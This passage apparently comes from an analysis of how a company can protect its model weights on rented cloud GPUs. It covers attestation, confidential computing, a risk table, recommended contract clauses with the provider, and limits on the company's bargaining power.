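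If someone steals the weights from the provider, a cap of 12 months' fees limits compensation to $4.8 million, less than a tenth of the training cost. If the contract excludes the value of the customer's content, the company may get nothing for the weights. Compensation can't make the weights secret again, so preventing the theft is worth far more to this company than being compensated for it.

Prevention is also fairly cheap. At the 1–3% loss of throughput that Asad and Grunseid consider achievable with tuned software, confidential mode costs the equivalent of $4,000 to $12,000 a month in capacity, plus the staff time to run the key broker and approve reference values. The main risks then divide as follows:

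| Risk | What attestation does | What the contract does | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies the weights from memory | Prevents it unless the isolation fails | Forbids it | Unpatched or unknown hardware flaws |
| The provider starts an ordinary VM by mistake | Withholds the key | Promises the right configuration | A delay while staff fix the server |
| A technician attaches recording equipment | Doesn't detect it | Requires guards, cameras and records | Theft that nobody notices |
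| A government demands the weights | Leaves the provider with only encrypted files | Requires a challenge and, if lawful, a warning | Secret orders to alter the system |
| The provider fails or ends the service | Nothing | Gives notice, credits and time to leave | The cost of moving |
| A thief obtains a chip's attestation key | Accepts forged evidence | Usually nothing, because the chip maker isn't a party | Almost the whole risk |
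| Users copy the model's behaviour through its answers | Nothing | Nothing in the cloud contract | The company's own limits on its users |
| The company's own employee leaks the weights | Nothing | Nothing in the cloud contract | The company's own controls |

Relying on the attestation key moves the company's trust to the hardware supplier, as the Swiss NCSC points out, but its contract is with the cloud provider. The company has probably accepted no more than a software licence from Intel or NVIDIA, and such licences usually disclaim most liability. If a flaw in the processor exposes the weights, the cloud provider can argue that it configured the machine correctly, and the chip maker can argue that it promised this customer nothing.

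Neither contract terms nor attestation protects a model from leaking through normal use. A competitor can ask the model questions and collect enough answers to train an imitation, and an attested server will answer them just as any other server would. The company itself has to limit how much each user can ask and look for suspicious patterns.

### Clauses to add

Ordinary cloud terms don't make attestation results matter legally. The company could ask for clauses that do:

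- The provider supplies fresh, signed evidence from the processor and every GPU whenever the company asks, and not only its own verdict on that evidence.
- The contract lists the required protections, including confidential mode on all GPUs, encrypted links between them and debugging switched off.
- The provider publishes source code and reproducible builds for its software inside the VM. If it can't, it lets an assessor chosen by the company inspect the code.
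- The provider announces new reference values before an update and installs security fixes within a fixed number of days.
- The company or an independent party runs the verifier and the key broker, and the provider may not require a copy of the key.
- The provider records every physical intervention on the company's servers and reports any that it didn't plan.
- The provider warns the company of legal demands, including demands to alter hardware or software, unless the law forbids it.
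- A higher liability cap applies to theft of the weights, and the contract doesn't exclude their value.

The deadline for security fixes has to allow for embargoes. With Fabricked, AMD published its bulletin about four months after its main fixes. A provider bound by such an embargo couldn't explain the danger to the company, but it could still announce that a new firmware version was in place and should become the minimum.

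The contract should also specify who is responsible when attestation fails. A wrong GPU setting is the provider's mistake, and the time until it fixes the server should count as downtime under the service level agreement. But if the company updates its own container image and forgets to register the new hash, the provider is not at fault. Both sides can usually use the verifier's log to determine which case occurred, so they should agree in advance to keep it and accept it as evidence.

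A long contract should also give the company the right to move to newer machines or leave without a penalty if the hardware becomes unsafe. Unmitigated Risk, whose author supports confidential computing, describes the technology's hardware root of trust as having "a demonstrated shelf life". If researchers extract keys from a generation of processors in the second year of a five-year contract, firmware updates may be unable to restore trust in them.

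A company that spends $400,000 a month may not have the bargaining power to get all of this from a large provider. Because it controls the key broker, it can require confidential mode, set minimum firmware versions and accept only chips on its own list, all without the provider's consent. It needs the provider's agreement to get records of physical access, notice of legal demands or a higher liability cap. If the provider refuses those terms, the company has to accept the risk, pay for dedicated hardware in a building it controls, or keep its most valuable weights off rented machines.
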